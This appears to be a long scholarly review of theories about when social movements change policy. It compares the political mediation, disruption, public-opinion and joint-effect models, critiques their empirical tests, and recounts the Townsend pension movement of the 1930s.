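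The formula is more specific than this objection suggests. Its five conditions can be present or absent in 32 combinations, and it predicts progressive policy from only 7. In all 7, the movement is strong, obstacles are absent and at least one partner is present. Amenta and Elliott also expect movements to lack influence where voting is restricted or patronage-based parties dominate.

| Repeated observation | Meaning for the model |
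|---|---|
| Policy stays the same despite a strong movement, a partner and no obstacles | The combination is not sufficient |
| A strong movement changes policy without a partner, or despite obstacles | Movements do not need the conditions in the formula |
| Movements have the same effect in every political context | The central claim is wrong |
| Policy changes without a strong movement | No contradiction, because other routes exist |

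These tests work only if researchers decide in advance what counts as a "strong" movement or an "assertive" campaign, and apply the same rules to failures as to successes.

Three states with generous pensions from 1936 to 1938 did not fit any of the combinations Amenta and Elliott found. Pennsylvania had patronage-based parties, which should have ruled it out, but it only just counted as generous. Wyoming was also fairly close to the cut-off, and Amenta and Elliott suggest they may have set the standard too low.

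Kansas is harder to explain. It had no serious obstacles, but it adopted generous pensions without the movement, party and agency conditions that should have produced them. Amenta and Elliott suggest that their measures may have missed a movement. An organisation called the People's Annuity Plan was demanding $25 a week, and three candidates for governor in 1938 called for higher pensions. This explanation is possible, but it was not part of the original test, and the election came in the last of the three years they were trying to explain. Kansas is consistent with the formula, since a state can adopt generous pensions for other reasons, but it shows how easily a researcher can find a movement after the fact.

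The movement's contribution is harder to show when the government was already friendly. The rival view that parties and agencies drive policy also predicts generous pensions in states with a Democratic government and a strong agency but without democratic obstacles. If such a state also had a strong movement, its generous pensions fit either theory. It is more useful to compare states that had either a Democratic government or a strong agency, but not both, and see whether those with strong movements were more generous than those without.

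In Amenta and Elliott's results for 1936 to 1938, both combinations that included a strong agency led to generous pensions whether or not the movement was well organised. The movement had a clear role only in the combinations that included assertive action. These results therefore support the assertive route better than they support the claim that all three partners are interchangeable.

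## Two rival views, that disruption suffices and that movements add little

Two groups of scholars reject the political mediation model for opposite reasons. One group thinks poor people win by disrupting the institutions around them, and that patient organising hinders them. The other thinks public opinion, parties and government agencies determine most policy, whatever movements do. Amenta and colleagues place Piven among those who see movements as highly influential, and Skocpol and Burstein among those who see them as rarely influential.

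### Disruption as a source of power

In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward studied four American movements: those of unemployed and industrial workers in the 1930s, and the civil rights and welfare rights movements after the Second World War. They argued that power comes mainly from wealth and the control of force, and that votes do little to offset either, so poor people who keep to the rules of electoral politics have little influence. But poor people can also use disruption, which Piven and Cloward define as "the withdrawal of a crucial contribution on which others depend". A factory stops when its workers walk out, and a landlord may go bankrupt when tenants stop paying rent.

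Disruption in this sense doesn't have to be violent, and powerful groups use it too. Piven and Cloward describe a New York housing commissioner who tried in the 1930s to enforce the housing code. Five savings banks, which owned 400 buildings on the Lower East Side, threatened to vacate them rather than comply, and the commissioner backed down.

A group gains most from disruption if its contribution is essential, its target has something to concede and the group can protect itself from reprisals. Suppose the residents with lead pipes stop paying their water bills. A utility that gets half its income from their neighbourhoods has to respond, while one that gets 2 per cent can wait. A bankrupt utility could not replace the pipes, and any utility might cut off the residents' water. Piven and Cloward acknowledge that the poor are usually badly placed on all three counts. They regard disruption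 as the only real power poor people have, but they think it is weak most of the time.

People's position also limits the kinds of disruption open to them. Officials often told welfare recipients to lobby the legislature instead of besieging relief offices. Piven and Cloward reply that few recipients could travel to the state capital and that legislators ignored those who did, while a crowd in a relief office was harder to ignore.

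### The case against organisations

The book's most disputed claim is that organisers waste these moments by building formal organisations. Organisers hope that an organisation will win concessions, which will attract members, who will help it win more. According to Piven and Cloward, this strategy fails because officials make concessions out of fear of disorder. When the disorder ends, the concessions stop, and the organisation has nothing to keep its members.

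Organising also takes people off the streets. Piven and Cloward complain that when workers went on strike, "organizers collected dues cards". Officials encouraged the new organisations because these threatened them less than crowds did, and leaders who came to depend on official support then discouraged disruption. Most of the organisations collapsed as protest subsided. The industrial unions survived, and Piven and Cloward attribute this to their members' unusually strong position in mass production.

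Amenta and colleagues report that bureaucratic organisations in Gamson's study of American challengers were more likely to win new advantages. This is evidence against Piven and Cloward's view but does not refute it, since a challenger with good prospects may find it easier to raise money for an office and staff. Piven and Cloward's own evidence has a similar weakness. They say that the industrial workers and the civil rights movement gained the most, partly because of their organisers' strategies. But industrial workers could also stop production, which the unemployed could not, so they might have won more whatever their organisers did.

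### Secure and insecure governments

Piven and Cloward write that the political impact of disruption is "mediated by the electoral-representative system", so their theory is partly a mediation argument too. Secure governments can ignore disorder that affects few important groups, as American governments did in the immigrant slums of the nineteenth century. They are more likely to use force when disorder threatens a central institution, as they did against striking railway workers.

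Governments become more vulnerable when economic upheaval weakens voters' party loyalties. In the 1932 election, for example, urban workers turned against the Republicans. Politicians then try to win over these voters with sympathetic statements, such as declarations about workers' rights. If hardship continues, these statements encourage people to demand what the politicians seemed to promise. Strikes or riots may follow while leaders are unsure whose votes they will need next. Ignoring the unrest makes leaders look weak, and using force may offend their supporters, so they make concessions.

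The concessions may not last. Piven and Cloward say that governments cut relief once the unemployed stop protesting, even if many still have no work. Reforms survive when powerful groups can tolerate them, as employers did after they found that unions helped to discipline the workforce.

Governments can also satisfy a movement's sympathisers without giving its members much. Piven and Cloward's example is the Social Security Act, whose insurance scheme paid nothing to people who had already retired. They conclude that the Act weakened support for the Townsend Plan while giving the elderly nothing. That conclusion is too harsh because, as Amenta and Elliott explain, the same Act created Old Age Assistance, which provided benefits immediately.

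Both theories require pressure and a suitable political setting, but they disagree about what each consists of. Amenta's model requires a well-organised movement with a partner, such as a friendly party or an electoral campaign, whereas Piven and Cloward's requires mass defiance and political leaders who are unsure of their support. If critics objected that legislators fear an election campaign more than a sit-in, Piven and Cloward could answer that disruption threatens politicians' hold on office by dividing the voters who elected them.

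### Tests of the disruption argument

Piven and Cloward argued that riots and other unrest in the 1960s caused a huge expansion of the welfare rolls. Albritton (1979) tested this claim with the same data, found no support for it, and offered another explanation for the growth.

Fording (2001), in *The Political Response to Black Insurgency*, asked why governments respond to unrest as they do. Earlier studies had concluded that democratic leaders often expand welfare after mass unrest, but had not adequately explained why. According to pluralist theory, power is spread among many groups, and unrest is one way for a group to press its demands. According to social control theory, the government mainly wants to restore order and uses both welfare and prison to do so.

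Fording compared the two theories using combined data from American states in the 1960s and 1970s. He estimated how black political violence was related to the proportion of people in prison and the proportion receiving Aid to Families with Dependent Children, which was then the main cash benefit for poor families. The results strongly supported the social control theory.

This supports Piven and Cloward's view of officials' motives, but a group that gains benefits while more of its members go to prison could end up worse off. The study measured violence, which is only one kind of disruption, so the result may not apply to strikes or rent strikes.

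The timing of one 1930s reform is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Massad pointed out in *Disruption, Organization, and Reform* that strikes were rare when Congress passed Section 7(a), the 1933 provision that recognised workers' right to organise. Piven and Cloward could call it an early gesture towards restless voters, of the kind they expect before mass strikes begin. But if so, electoral instability would have produced the reform without disruption.

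The 1930s and 1960s are poor tests of whether a government's insecurity or its friendliness to a movement matters more, because governments in both decades were insecure and friendly at once. In the 1930s the Democrats had to hold on to voters who had recently changed sides, but they also had large majorities and many members who wanted reform. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to compare similar disruption under governments that were insecure and friendly, only insecure, only friendly, and neither.

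| Government | Piven and Cloward | Political mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly and insecure | Concessions likely | Policy change likely if the movement is well organised |
| Friendly and secure | Concessions unlikely | Policy change likely if the movement is well organised |
| Unfriendly and insecure | Concessions likely | Policy change likely only with assertive action or a strong agency |
| Unfriendly and secure | Concessions unlikely | Policy change likely only with assertive action or a strong agency |

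The two middle rows matter most. If disruption wins concessions from insecure but unfriendly governments, even without strong organisations or election campaigns, Piven and Cloward have the better explanation. If organised movements do well under friendly governments with safe majorities, the mediation model is the better explanation. Researchers would need to measure insecurity before the protest begins, for instance by recent swings in the vote.

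### Officials who follow public opinion

Burstein's argument, like the mediation model, starts from politicians' wish to be re-elected. When the public considers an issue important and clearly favours one side, politicians have good reason to take that side. Amenta and Elliott add that politicians should do so even if it means abandoning their earlier positions. A movement will then fail if the majority opposes its demand, and if the majority already supports the demand, politicians will grant it because of public opinion rather than the movement.

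This view leaves movements a limited role. Suppose 70 per cent of voters want the state to replace lead pipes and care enough to base their vote on it. A governor who knows this will act with or without a rally. A residents' movement could still make a difference if it raised support from 40 to 70 per cent, made existing supporters care more, or corrected a governor's mistaken view of what voters wanted.

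In 2002, Burstein and the sociologist April Linton reviewed tests that leading sociology and political science journals had published from 1990 to 2000. They found that parties, interest groups and movement organisations affected policy no more than half the time. Parties did so about as often as the other organisations. They also found some evidence that organisations had more effect when they gave elected officials information or resources relevant to the officials' chances of re-election, which fits the mediation model well.

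In *Testing Theories about Advocacy and Public Policy* (2019), Burstein later examined all the tests of theories about advocacy published in 25 journals from 2000 to 2018. The articles tested 19 theories, most of which held that advocacy affects policy because officials worry about elections. The theories' predictions fitted the data just over half the time. Amenta and colleagues' 2010 count looks more favourable to movements, but they counted a movement as influential if even one measure of its activity was positively related to the outcome.

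A success rate of about half does not show whether movements matter. If movements influence policy under friendly governments but not hostile ones, studies that ignore the difference will get mixed results. Weak effects or poor measures would produce them too. Counting tests also gives little information about the size of the effects.

The opinion argument works best for simple questions that voters follow closely. Many people may want safe water without having a view on whether the bill should cover private homes or how quickly the agency should hire contractors. A movement could shape those details without changing anyone's mind about lead. Even on prominent issues, officials do not always follow public opinion. Amenta and Elliott describe the failure of a 1939 Senate bill that would have paid pensions of $40 a month, about the median amount the public favoured and twice the average payment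 at the time.

### Reforming parties and capable agencies

A second sceptical view, the institutional politics view, attributes policy to the parties and agencies inside government. In one version, which Amenta and Elliott tested against the mediation model, the formula is

DEMOCRATIC\*ADMINISTRATIVE\*obstacles → PROGRESSIVE POLICY

Unlike the mediation formula, this formula requires both a Democratic government and a strong agency, and it leaves out mobilisation. A capable agency also helps by making the public more willing to trust a new programme.

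The argument has strong examples. Many of the largest additions to American social policy came when Democrats controlled the presidency and Congress, including the New Deal, Medicare and Medicaid in 1965, and the Affordable Care Act in 2010. Amenta and Elliott note that one more Republican senator in 2009 would have prevented the Affordable Care Act. States also differ sharply by party in whether they accept the Act's money for Medicaid.

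The view that parties matter more than movements also helps to explain why some states adopted generous pensions without a strong movement. But Burstein and Linton found in their review that parties affected policy no more often than other organisations, which is a problem for this view too. And if a movement helped to elect the reforming party, the party's victory is partly the movement's achievement.

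### Similar places with and without a movement

The sceptics disagree with proponents of the mediation model about what a movement adds when public opinion and party control are the same. A test would compare two hypothetical states where 70 per cent of voters want new pipes, the same party governs and the water agencies are equally capable, but residents have organised in only one. If both states replace pipes at the same rate, the sceptics are right about this case. If the organised state replaces them faster, opinion and party control cannot be the whole explanation.

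To support the mediation model, researchers would also need pairs of states with unsympathetic governments, because the model predicts that the difference within a pair will vary with the political setting. If organised residents gained just as much there with the same limited protest, movements would matter, but the model would be wrong about when they do.

These comparisons depend on when opinion is measured. If the residents' campaign raised support from 50 to 70 per cent, a researcher who matched their state with one where support was already 70 per cent would hide the campaign's main effect. Matching the states on opinion before the campaign would avoid this, although opinion might later change for reasons unrelated to the campaign.

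Comparisons on this scale are rare because the data are hard to collect. Amenta and colleagues point out that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, gathers figures on its members' economies and parties but not on their social movements. Researchers usually have to find data on movements in archives. Burstein also found that articles rarely test competing theories against each other, though Amenta and Elliott's pension study does.

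## The joint-effect view and its tests

The political scientist Marco Giugni accepts much of what the sceptics say. Movements are minorities with little power, so he expects them to have a moderate effect on policy at best. But he thinks protest can help change policy when politicians or the public already favour the cause, and he calls this the joint-effect model.

Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, compared the joint-effect model with two alternatives. In the direct-effect model, protest changes policy by itself. In the indirect-effect model, it first wins over politicians or the public, who then bring about the change. In the joint-effect model, protest changes policy only when it is strong and coincides with existing support. If a rally persuades a hostile public to support replacing lead pipes, and the governor then acts, the effect is indirect. If the public and the governor already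 wanted new pipes, and the rally gets the governor to act, the effect is joint.

### Where the two models disagree

Amenta and Elliott wrote the strict version of Giugni's model as

MOBILIZATION\*DEMOCRATIC\*SUPPORT\*obstacles → PROGRESSIVE POLICY

A movement needs both a friendly party and favourable public opinion (SUPPORT), and neither assertive action nor a capable agency can replace them.

Counting the possible settings shows how far the joint-effect view differs from the mediation model. There are 16 settings for a well-organised movement in a place without democratic obstacles, because assertive action, a friendly party, a capable agency and public support can each be present or absent.

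| Setting | Number | Mediation model | Joint-effect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly party and public support | 4 | Gains | Gains |
| Friendly party without public support | 4 | Gains | No gains |
| No friendly party, but assertive action or a capable agency | 6 | Gains | No gains |
| No friendly party, assertive action or capable agency | 2 | No gains | No gains |

The mediation model predicts gains in 14 settings, and the joint-effect model predicts gains in only 4 of those 14. A movement that wins with both a friendly party and public support is therefore evidence for both models. Only the 10 settings in the middle rows, where the predictions differ, can distinguish between them. The count does not measure how often each setting occurs, and some may be rare.

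Giugni also states a looser version, in which a strong movement needs either an ally or favourable public opinion. If "ally" means a friendly party, this version predicts gains in 12 settings, and the mediation model predicts gains in 11 of them. In the twelfth, the movement has public support and nothing else. Because the predictions are so similar, evidence for the looser version does little to show which theory is right.

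### American protest from 1975 to 1995

Giugni tested the three models on the American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements. He counted the protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the New York Times and compared each year's total with the change in policy a year later. He measured policy by the Environmental Protection Agency's share of the federal budget, the states' environmental spending, nuclear power's share of electricity, permits to build nuclear plants, and defence's share of the budget.

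He measured allies by the Democrats' share of seats in Congress and by the number of public statements in which politicians supported a movement's aims. He used polls to measure public opinion. To test for joint effects, he multiplied the number of protests by these measures.

Protest alone had no significant effect in the direction a movement wanted. The one significant result was that defence spending rose faster after years with more peace protest. Giugni found no two-step effects either. Peace protests led to more pro-peace statements by politicians, but those statements did not lead to lower defence spending.

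Some of the joint effects looked stronger. The coefficients below work much like correlations, so zero means no link. For the antinuclear and peace movements, a negative coefficient is in the direction campaigners wanted.

| Combination | Policy a year later | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ecology protest × Democratic seats | Environmental agency's budget share | 0.04 |
| Ecology protest × supportive statements | Environmental agency's budget share | 0.48 |
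| Ecology protest × supportive statements × opinion | Environmental agency's budget share | 0.66 |
| Antinuclear protest × opinion | Nuclear share of electricity | −0.49 |
| Peace protest × Democratic seats | Defence share of budget | 0.45 |

All but the first are significant at the 10 per cent level, a threshold Giugni accepted because his series were short. He concluded that the ecology movement benefited from allies and the antinuclear movement from public opinion, while the peace movement had no effect even with support. He had expected the peace movement to do worst, because governments have less room to give way on foreign policy and defence is close to a state's core interests.

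The ecology results do not quite support the strict formula. Its DEMOCRATIC term refers to a friendly party in power, but the number of Democratic seats made no difference to what ecology protest achieved. Politicians who spoke up for the environment did seem to make a difference, but a party can hold a majority even if few of its members speak up.

Even that result is uncertain. The usual interaction model includes protest, allies and their product as separate terms, but Giugni included only the product. Supportive statements had a coefficient of 0.37 by themselves, so much of the 0.48 may come from the statements rather than their combination with protest. Giugni acknowledged that leaving out the separate terms could bias the results, but he did so because he had only 16 to 20 yearly observations for each of these tests, too few to estimate several overlapping effects.

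He also tested 25 coefficients for joint effects. Six were significant, one of them in the wrong direction, and chance alone would produce two or three significant results. Three of the six concern nuclear power's share of electricity and use much of the same data, so they amount to little more than one finding.

The failure to find direct effects is also weak evidence against them. With 20 observations, a true correlation of 0.3 would reach significance at the usual 5 per cent level only about a quarter of the time. Protest was also partly a reaction to policy. Ecology protest grew under Presidents Reagan and Bush and fell to its lowest level under President Clinton. If unsympathetic governments provoke protest and hold down environmental spending, a simple comparison will make protest look less effective than it is. Giugni argued that adding other causes to the analysis would probably shrink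 the movements' estimated effects further, but in this case it could enlarge them.

In one of his additional tests, which bears on assertive action, Giugni replaced protest with the money that movement-related political action committees spent on sympathetic candidates. He found no effect on policy, with or without allies and favourable public opinion. This counts slightly against the mediation model, but Giugni called the measure very crude, and donations do not threaten a legislator as thousands of organised voters can.

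### Thirty periods in three countries

Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, used QCA to reanalyse Giugni's earlier data on the same three movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland. They compared 14 periods of strong protest with 16 periods of weak protest. For each period, they recorded whether public opinion was favourable, whether the movement had allies in parliament, and whether policy had moved in the movement's favour two years later, or five years later for nuclear power. They concluded that protest changed policy only in combination with other conditions, as the joint-effect model holds.

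Their tables support that conclusion less strongly than they suggest. Under the coding they used to compare movements, the 14 periods of strong protest divide as follows.

| Support for the movement | Periods of strong protest | Periods followed by policy change |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable opinion and allies | 3 | 1 |
| Favourable opinion only | 4 | 2 |
| Allies only | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 5 | 2 |

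If the strict joint-effect model were right, policy would have changed in all three periods in the first row and in none of the others. But the antinuclear movements in Switzerland and the United States combined strong protest with favourable opinion and allies from 1977 to 1979, and policy did not change. Environmental policy did change after strong protest in Switzerland in 1985–86 and in the United States in 1987–90, when the movements had neither favourable opinion nor allies. Policy also changed about as often after weak protest (6 of 16 periods) as after strong protest (5 of 14). Several of those six were peace movement cases from just after the Vietnam War or around the end of the Cold War, when governments had other reasons to spend less on defence.

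The measure of allies is poor, so these exceptions do not refute the model. Giugni and Yamasaki multiplied the friendly party's share of seats by an index of the number of parties in parliament. Swiss left-wing parties with 25 per cent of the seats in a six-party system scored 150, while American Democrats with 59 per cent in a two-party system scored 118. The cut-off was 127, so they counted American movements as having no allies despite this Democratic majority in Congress.

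They also compared the countries, using different cut-offs. In Italy, policy seemed to change only when protest, opinion and allies were all present, exactly as the strict model predicts. But this result depends on small differences in scores and an apparent mistake. The cut-off for having allies was 121, and Italian environmentalists scored 122 in the period when they won and 120 in the period when they did not. The other Italian success, the antinuclear campaign of 1986, scored only 94.5, yet the table lists it as having allies. If that case were corrected, strong protest and favourable opinion would be enough in Italy, as the looser version of the model predicts.

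The history of the Italian campaign is more informative than its score. Nearly all the parties supported nuclear power until the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, after which every major party except the Christian Democrats changed sides. The Christian Democrats followed just before a 1987 referendum, hoping to make the vote matter less, and the result was a moratorium on nuclear power. Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium in 1990, after antinuclear protest had faded.

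Both votes count as assertive action in the mediation model. Giugni and Yamasaki did not include assertive action as a condition, so their analysis could not detect it. Italy is still an awkward case because its governing parties relied heavily on patronage, which the model treats as an obstacle. Chernobyl might also have ended the nuclear programme without much of a movement.

A companion article, *A Boolean Analysis of Movement Impact on Nuclear Energy Policy* (2010), argues, contrary to most research on protest, that major change on prominent issues such as nuclear power sometimes requires a movement to keep a low profile, and that strong mobilisation may make change less likely. The Swiss moratorium fits this argument. But people may also stop protesting because they expect to win a vote, in which case low mobilisation would be a sign of approaching success rather than a cause of it.

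### Environmental hearings and laws

The sociologist Jon Agnone found clearer effects when he studied laws instead of budgets. His 2007 article, *Amplifying Public Opinion*, covered American federal environmental legislation from 1960 to 1998 and used data from the New York Times. Grist's *Where does our power originate* describes how he compared the effects of protest, institutional advocacy and public opinion. *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest*, a summary by Climate Emergency Fund, which funds such protest, reports his estimate that each additional protest the newspaper covered raised the likelihood of legislation by 1.2 per cent. If these increases compound, 20 more protests would raise the likelihood by about 27 per cent.

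Agnone also found that public opinion had more influence when protest was high. An earlier version of the study covered 406 pro-environmental bills that Congress passed between 1960 and 1994. The University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004) reports that, in this version, opinion had little effect unless protests drew politicians' attention to it. This is a useful reply to Burstein's argument that officials simply follow the public. Most voters may want cleaner rivers for years while legislators work on other issues, and protest can make further delay riskier for those legislators.

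Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters (2020) contrast Agnone's "amplification model", in which protest strengthens the effect of opinion, with Giugni's joint-effect model, in which opinion strengthens the effect of protest. A regression cannot distinguish the two, because both appear as the product of protest and opinion. But they differ on what protest achieves when opinion is unfavourable. The joint-effect model implies that it achieves nothing if the movement also lacks allies. Agnone's estimate of a direct effect suggests that it still achieves something, although the estimate is an average over 39 years and could come entirely from the years when opinion was favourable.

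Susan Olzak and Sarah Soule (2009) analysed environmental hearings and legislation over much the same period, from 1961 to 1990, and found that protest did not directly affect whether laws passed. Activity through institutional channels led to more congressional hearings. The party make-up of Congress affected whether major environmental laws passed, but not environmental laws in general.

In *Where and How Do Movements Matter?*, a working paper on the same three decades, Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006) tested the mediation argument more directly. They expected lobbying and strong organisations to work best in a favourable political climate, and protest to matter more in an unfavourable one. The results differed by policy stage.

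| | Hearings | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the movement | Yes | No |
| Stronger effect of organisations and lobbying in a favourable climate | Yes | No |
| Positive effect of protest in an unfavourable climate | Not reported | Yes |
| Extra effect when protest and lobbying are both high | No | Yes |

Hearings in turn made laws more likely, so the movement could affect legislation through the agenda.

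The third row is hard to reconcile with the joint-effect model, which predicts that protest will have the least effect when the political climate is unfavourable. It fits the mediation model better, though not exactly, because a march is not necessarily assertive action. The published version, Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy's *Movement organizations, synergistic tactics and environmental public policy*, finds that the movement affected laws only when protest and institutional activity were both high. Neither model includes this combination of two tactics, which is different from combining protest with allies or public opinion.

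Much of the disagreement among these studies could come from measuring different outcomes. Congress can pass an environmental law without giving the agency more money, so Agnone and Giugni could both be right about their own outcomes. Findings about hearings could also differ from findings about laws, because holding a hearing requires much less of legislators than passing a law.

### The Equal Rights Amendment

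Studies of American states have many more observations than national studies, which have only one a year. Soule and Olzak (2004) used state data to study the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have put equality of the sexes into the Constitution. Congress sent it to the states in 1972, and 35 of the required 38 had ratified it when the deadline passed in 1982.

Johnson and colleagues used a hazard-rate model, which estimates how each condition changes the chance that a state yet to ratify will do so next. They report that favourable public opinion and stronger movement organisations both contributed to ratification. This is evidence against the claim that movements add nothing once opinion is taken into account. It does not show that organisations need favourable opinion, since two conditions can each help without depending on the other.

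Scholars have described the amendment study's findings on that question differently. Amenta and colleagues say that two studies in their review, this one and Giugni's 2007 article, looked for interactions and found no significant ones. They are mistaken about Giugni's article, which reports six significant interactions. Giugni lists the amendment study among those that found movements' effects to be conditional.

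### How much the 2010 count shows

Amenta and colleagues' count of 47 conditional effects out of 50 is weaker support for conditional theories than it first appears. Only 18 of the 47 involved partisan context, the condition that the mediation and joint-effect models share, and 12 of those 18 concerned movements for the rights of women, black Americans and other minorities. Of the six analyses of environmental movements, only one found that partisan context mattered. Both models could explain the cases where a movement did better under a friendly party.

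The count is also suspiciously one-sided. Of the 54 analyses, 49 looked for an interaction, and 47 of those found one. Interactions are hard to detect, so many more of the 49 should have failed to find one even if every interaction were real.

Joint effects are hard to detect because estimating them takes more data than estimating an average effect. Suppose 20 states have friendly governments and 20 have unfriendly ones, and residents have organised in half of each group. A researcher can use all 40 states to estimate the average effect of organising on the number of pipes replaced. To find out whether the effect depends on the government, the researcher has to estimate it separately in each group of 20 and subtract one estimate from the other. The result is twice as uncertain as the average, so estimating the difference with the same precision would take 160 states. If the difference is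 only half as large as the average effect, detecting it as reliably would take 640 states.

Journals' preference for positive results, known as publication bias, probably explains part of the high success rate. A researcher who tries ten possible conditions can also build an article around the one that produces a positive result. Published estimates tend to be too large, because in a small sample only a large estimate reaches statistical significance. Some of the 47 results can be explained without such bias, because they came from QCA or historical comparison, where the researcher looks for combinations from the start and does not have to pass the same statistical test.

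The literature also focuses on large movements. If almost every movement in the sample is large, researchers cannot tell whether a small one would gain anything from the same friendly party. They also see few cases of a friendly party acting without a strong movement, and they need those cases to judge what the movement added.

A separate review suggests that movements do not need favourable public opinion to influence policy. *The Contextual Dependence of Movement Outcomes* (2010) analysed articles published in eleven sociology and political science journals from 1990 to 2007. Studies that took public opinion into account were generally no less likely to find that movements and interest groups had a direct effect on policy. This counts against the view that opinion explains the apparent influence of these groups. It is weaker evidence against the joint-effect model, because a study can control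 for opinion without testing whether protest works better when opinion is favourable.

### Newer studies of protest, opinion and allies

Much recent research on climate protest examines single steps between protest and policy. According to Climate Emergency Fund's summary, a 2024 study by Brehm and Gruhl found that Germans were 1.2 per cent more likely to report concern about climate change in the 14 days after a climate protest. In a 2023 study, Schürmann found that German legislators whose districts had more Fridays for Future protests posted more often about climate on Facebook and engaged more with climate policy in parliamentary debates.

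These results make the indirect-effect model more plausible than it looked in Giugni's data. He found no sign that protest changed public opinion, but he compared polls from one year to the next, and a change this small over two weeks would hardly have shown up in them. Neither study shows that the change in opinion or in legislators' behaviour led to a law.

Bernardi and colleagues point out that most studies of protest follow one movement or issue in a single country, which makes it hard to learn how the effects of protest depend on the setting. Oana's 2019 dissertation covered environmental and education policy in 26 European Union countries from 2002 to 2013, and combined public claim making (a category that includes protest), public opinion and elite support in one model. The results suggest that mobilisation affects policy.

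A comparison on that scale can show whether protest achieves more when elites and the public are supportive. To choose between the joint-effect and mediation models, researchers would also have to measure assertive action and the strength of agencies, as Amenta and Elliott did in their study of old-age pensions.

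## Old-age pensions and the Townsend Plan, 1934 to 1950

In 1933 the health department of Long Beach, California, laid off Francis Townsend, a 66-year-old physician. That September he began writing to the local newspaper to propose that the federal government pay a monthly pension to every American aged 60 or over who gave up paid work and promised to spend the whole sum within the month. He first set the pension at $150 and soon raised it to $200. A 2 per cent tax on every business transaction would cover the cost. Townsend expected the spending to revive trade and the retirements to open up jobs for the young, so he presented the plan as a cure for the Depression as well as for poverty in old age.

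The pension came to $2,400 a year, more than four times American output per person in 1935, which Mitchell (2001) puts at about $570 in *Townsend and Roosevelt*. Paying it to everyone over 60 would have taken about 40 per cent of national output. The 2 per cent tax would also have added up to far more than 2 per cent, because it applied to each sale along the way: the coal sold to a steel mill, the steel sold to a car maker, and then the car. An economist who apparently had the organisation's support told Congress that prices could rise by 24 per cent.

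Townsend and a local estate agent, Robert Clements, built an organisation around the plan. Clements hired about 300 recruiters, who earned a commission on what new members paid, according to Linda Gordon's *Creating the “Senior Citizen” Political Identity* in History News Network. By the end of 1934 there were about 1,000 clubs with about 150,000 members, according to W. Elliot Brownlee's review of Amenta's book *When Movements Matter*. By early 1936, Amenta and Elliott write, about 1.5 million people belonged to 8,000 clubs. The organisation was one of only 57 voluntary associations in American history to have enrolled 1 per cent of the country's adults.

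The clubs took part in elections from the start. In 1934 San Diego voters recalled a state assemblyman who had criticised Townsend, and John McGroarty, a poet and former journalist, won a seat in Congress on a Townsend platform. He introduced the first Townsend bill the next year. California's Republican governor, Frank Merriam, endorsed the plan during his 1934 campaign, while his opponent, Upton Sinclair, refused to. Because the plan was federal, Merriam could endorse it without having to change state policy. After winning, he had the legislature petition Congress for the plan and recommended no change in California's own pensions.

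### The Social Security Act

The Roosevelt administration was meanwhile preparing its own bill, which became the Social Security Act in August 1935. The House passed it by 372 votes to 33 and the Senate by 77 to 6, according to the Social Security Administration's *1935 Congressional Debates on Social Security*. The Act set up Old Age Insurance, the programme Americans now call Social Security, which promised future pensions to workers who paid in. It also set up Old Age Assistance, under which states paid needy old people straight away and the federal government matched the payments. Assistance remained the larger programme until the 1950s, so for most old people in this period a pension was a payment from their state, and its size varied widely from one state to the next.

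Townsend's organisation kept growing after Congress rejected its plan, and the administration treated it as an electoral danger. Roosevelt wrote in March 1935 that he expected more trouble in the coming election from Townsend and Huey Long, a Louisiana senator with his own redistribution plan, than from former president Herbert Hoover. Edwin Witte, who ran the committee that drafted the administration's bill, had already asked the FBI to investigate the organisation, but the FBI found nothing to prosecute.

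In 1936 a House committee under Jasper Bell of Missouri investigated the Townsend organisation with the administration's backing. Mitchell reports that Bell got the job because the Pendergast machine, Kansas City's patronage organisation, controlled his seat, so angry pensioners could not vote him out. In the mediation model, patronage-based parties are an obstacle to movements for this reason. The Townsend movement's opponents seem to have understood this and taken advantage of it.

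Roosevelt won in a landslide, and 71 per cent of voters who favoured the Townsend Plan still supported him. The threat had therefore been smaller than officials feared, but they had no regular polls with which to measure it.

### Initiatives and the 1939 vote

The movement had more opportunity in states that allowed ballot initiatives. In 1936 Colorado's National Annuity League won a vote that guaranteed people over 60 at least $45 a month, more than twice what the average state paid at the end of the decade. In 1938 a rival campaign in California, "Ham and Eggs", proposed to give elderly residents $30 every Thursday, and organisations in eight other states also pressed for initiatives. Voters rejected the 1938 proposals, and Californians rejected another version of "Ham and Eggs" in 1939.

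The movement did better in the congressional elections of 1938, when many candidates with Townsend endorsements won. *The Townsend Plan* (2024), from the UCI School of Social Sciences, reports that a Townsend caucus had more than 100 members by the late 1930s. But the 1938 elections also gave a coalition of Republicans and southern Democrats control of Congress.

Congress reconsidered old-age policy in 1939 because the administration, Republicans and the pension movement all wanted to change it. The administration blamed the recent recession partly on payroll taxes that were not yet paying for any benefits. Republicans wanted to stop those taxes from rising, and the pension movement wanted to replace the system with generous universal pensions. On 12 July, Senator Josh Lee of Oklahoma proposed a federal pension of $40 a month for every citizen over 60 without a job. The Senate rejected it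 55 to 16, according to Voteview's *76th Congress > Senate > Vote 61*.

The bill that Lee had tried to amend passed the House 364 to 2 and extended insurance benefits to widows, children and dependent parents, according to Voteview's *76th Congress > House > Vote 56*. The final law also raised the federal contribution to Old Age Assistance to as much as $20 a month per person, which gave more help to states that wanted to pay more.

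Pensions reached Congress again in 1941, but the war pushed them off the agenda, and later initiatives in the states failed. The next large change came in 1950, when President Truman and a Democratic Congress improved the insurance programme.

### The first studies

*A Hero for the Aged?*, the 1992 article that named the political mediation model, covered the whole period from 1934 to 1950. *Age for Leisure?* followed the 1999 study of California with a larger comparison of states in 2005. Its title echoes the movement's slogan, "Age for leisure; youth for work".

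Pensions are hard to compare across states because rich states could afford to pay more and the share of old people varied. To compare generous and less generous states, the 2005 study therefore predicted each state's average Old Age Assistance payment from its income per head and its share of elderly people, and treated the difference between the actual and predicted payments as the state's generosity. A state that was predicted to pay $20 a month but paid $26 would score 6, even if a richer state paid $30.

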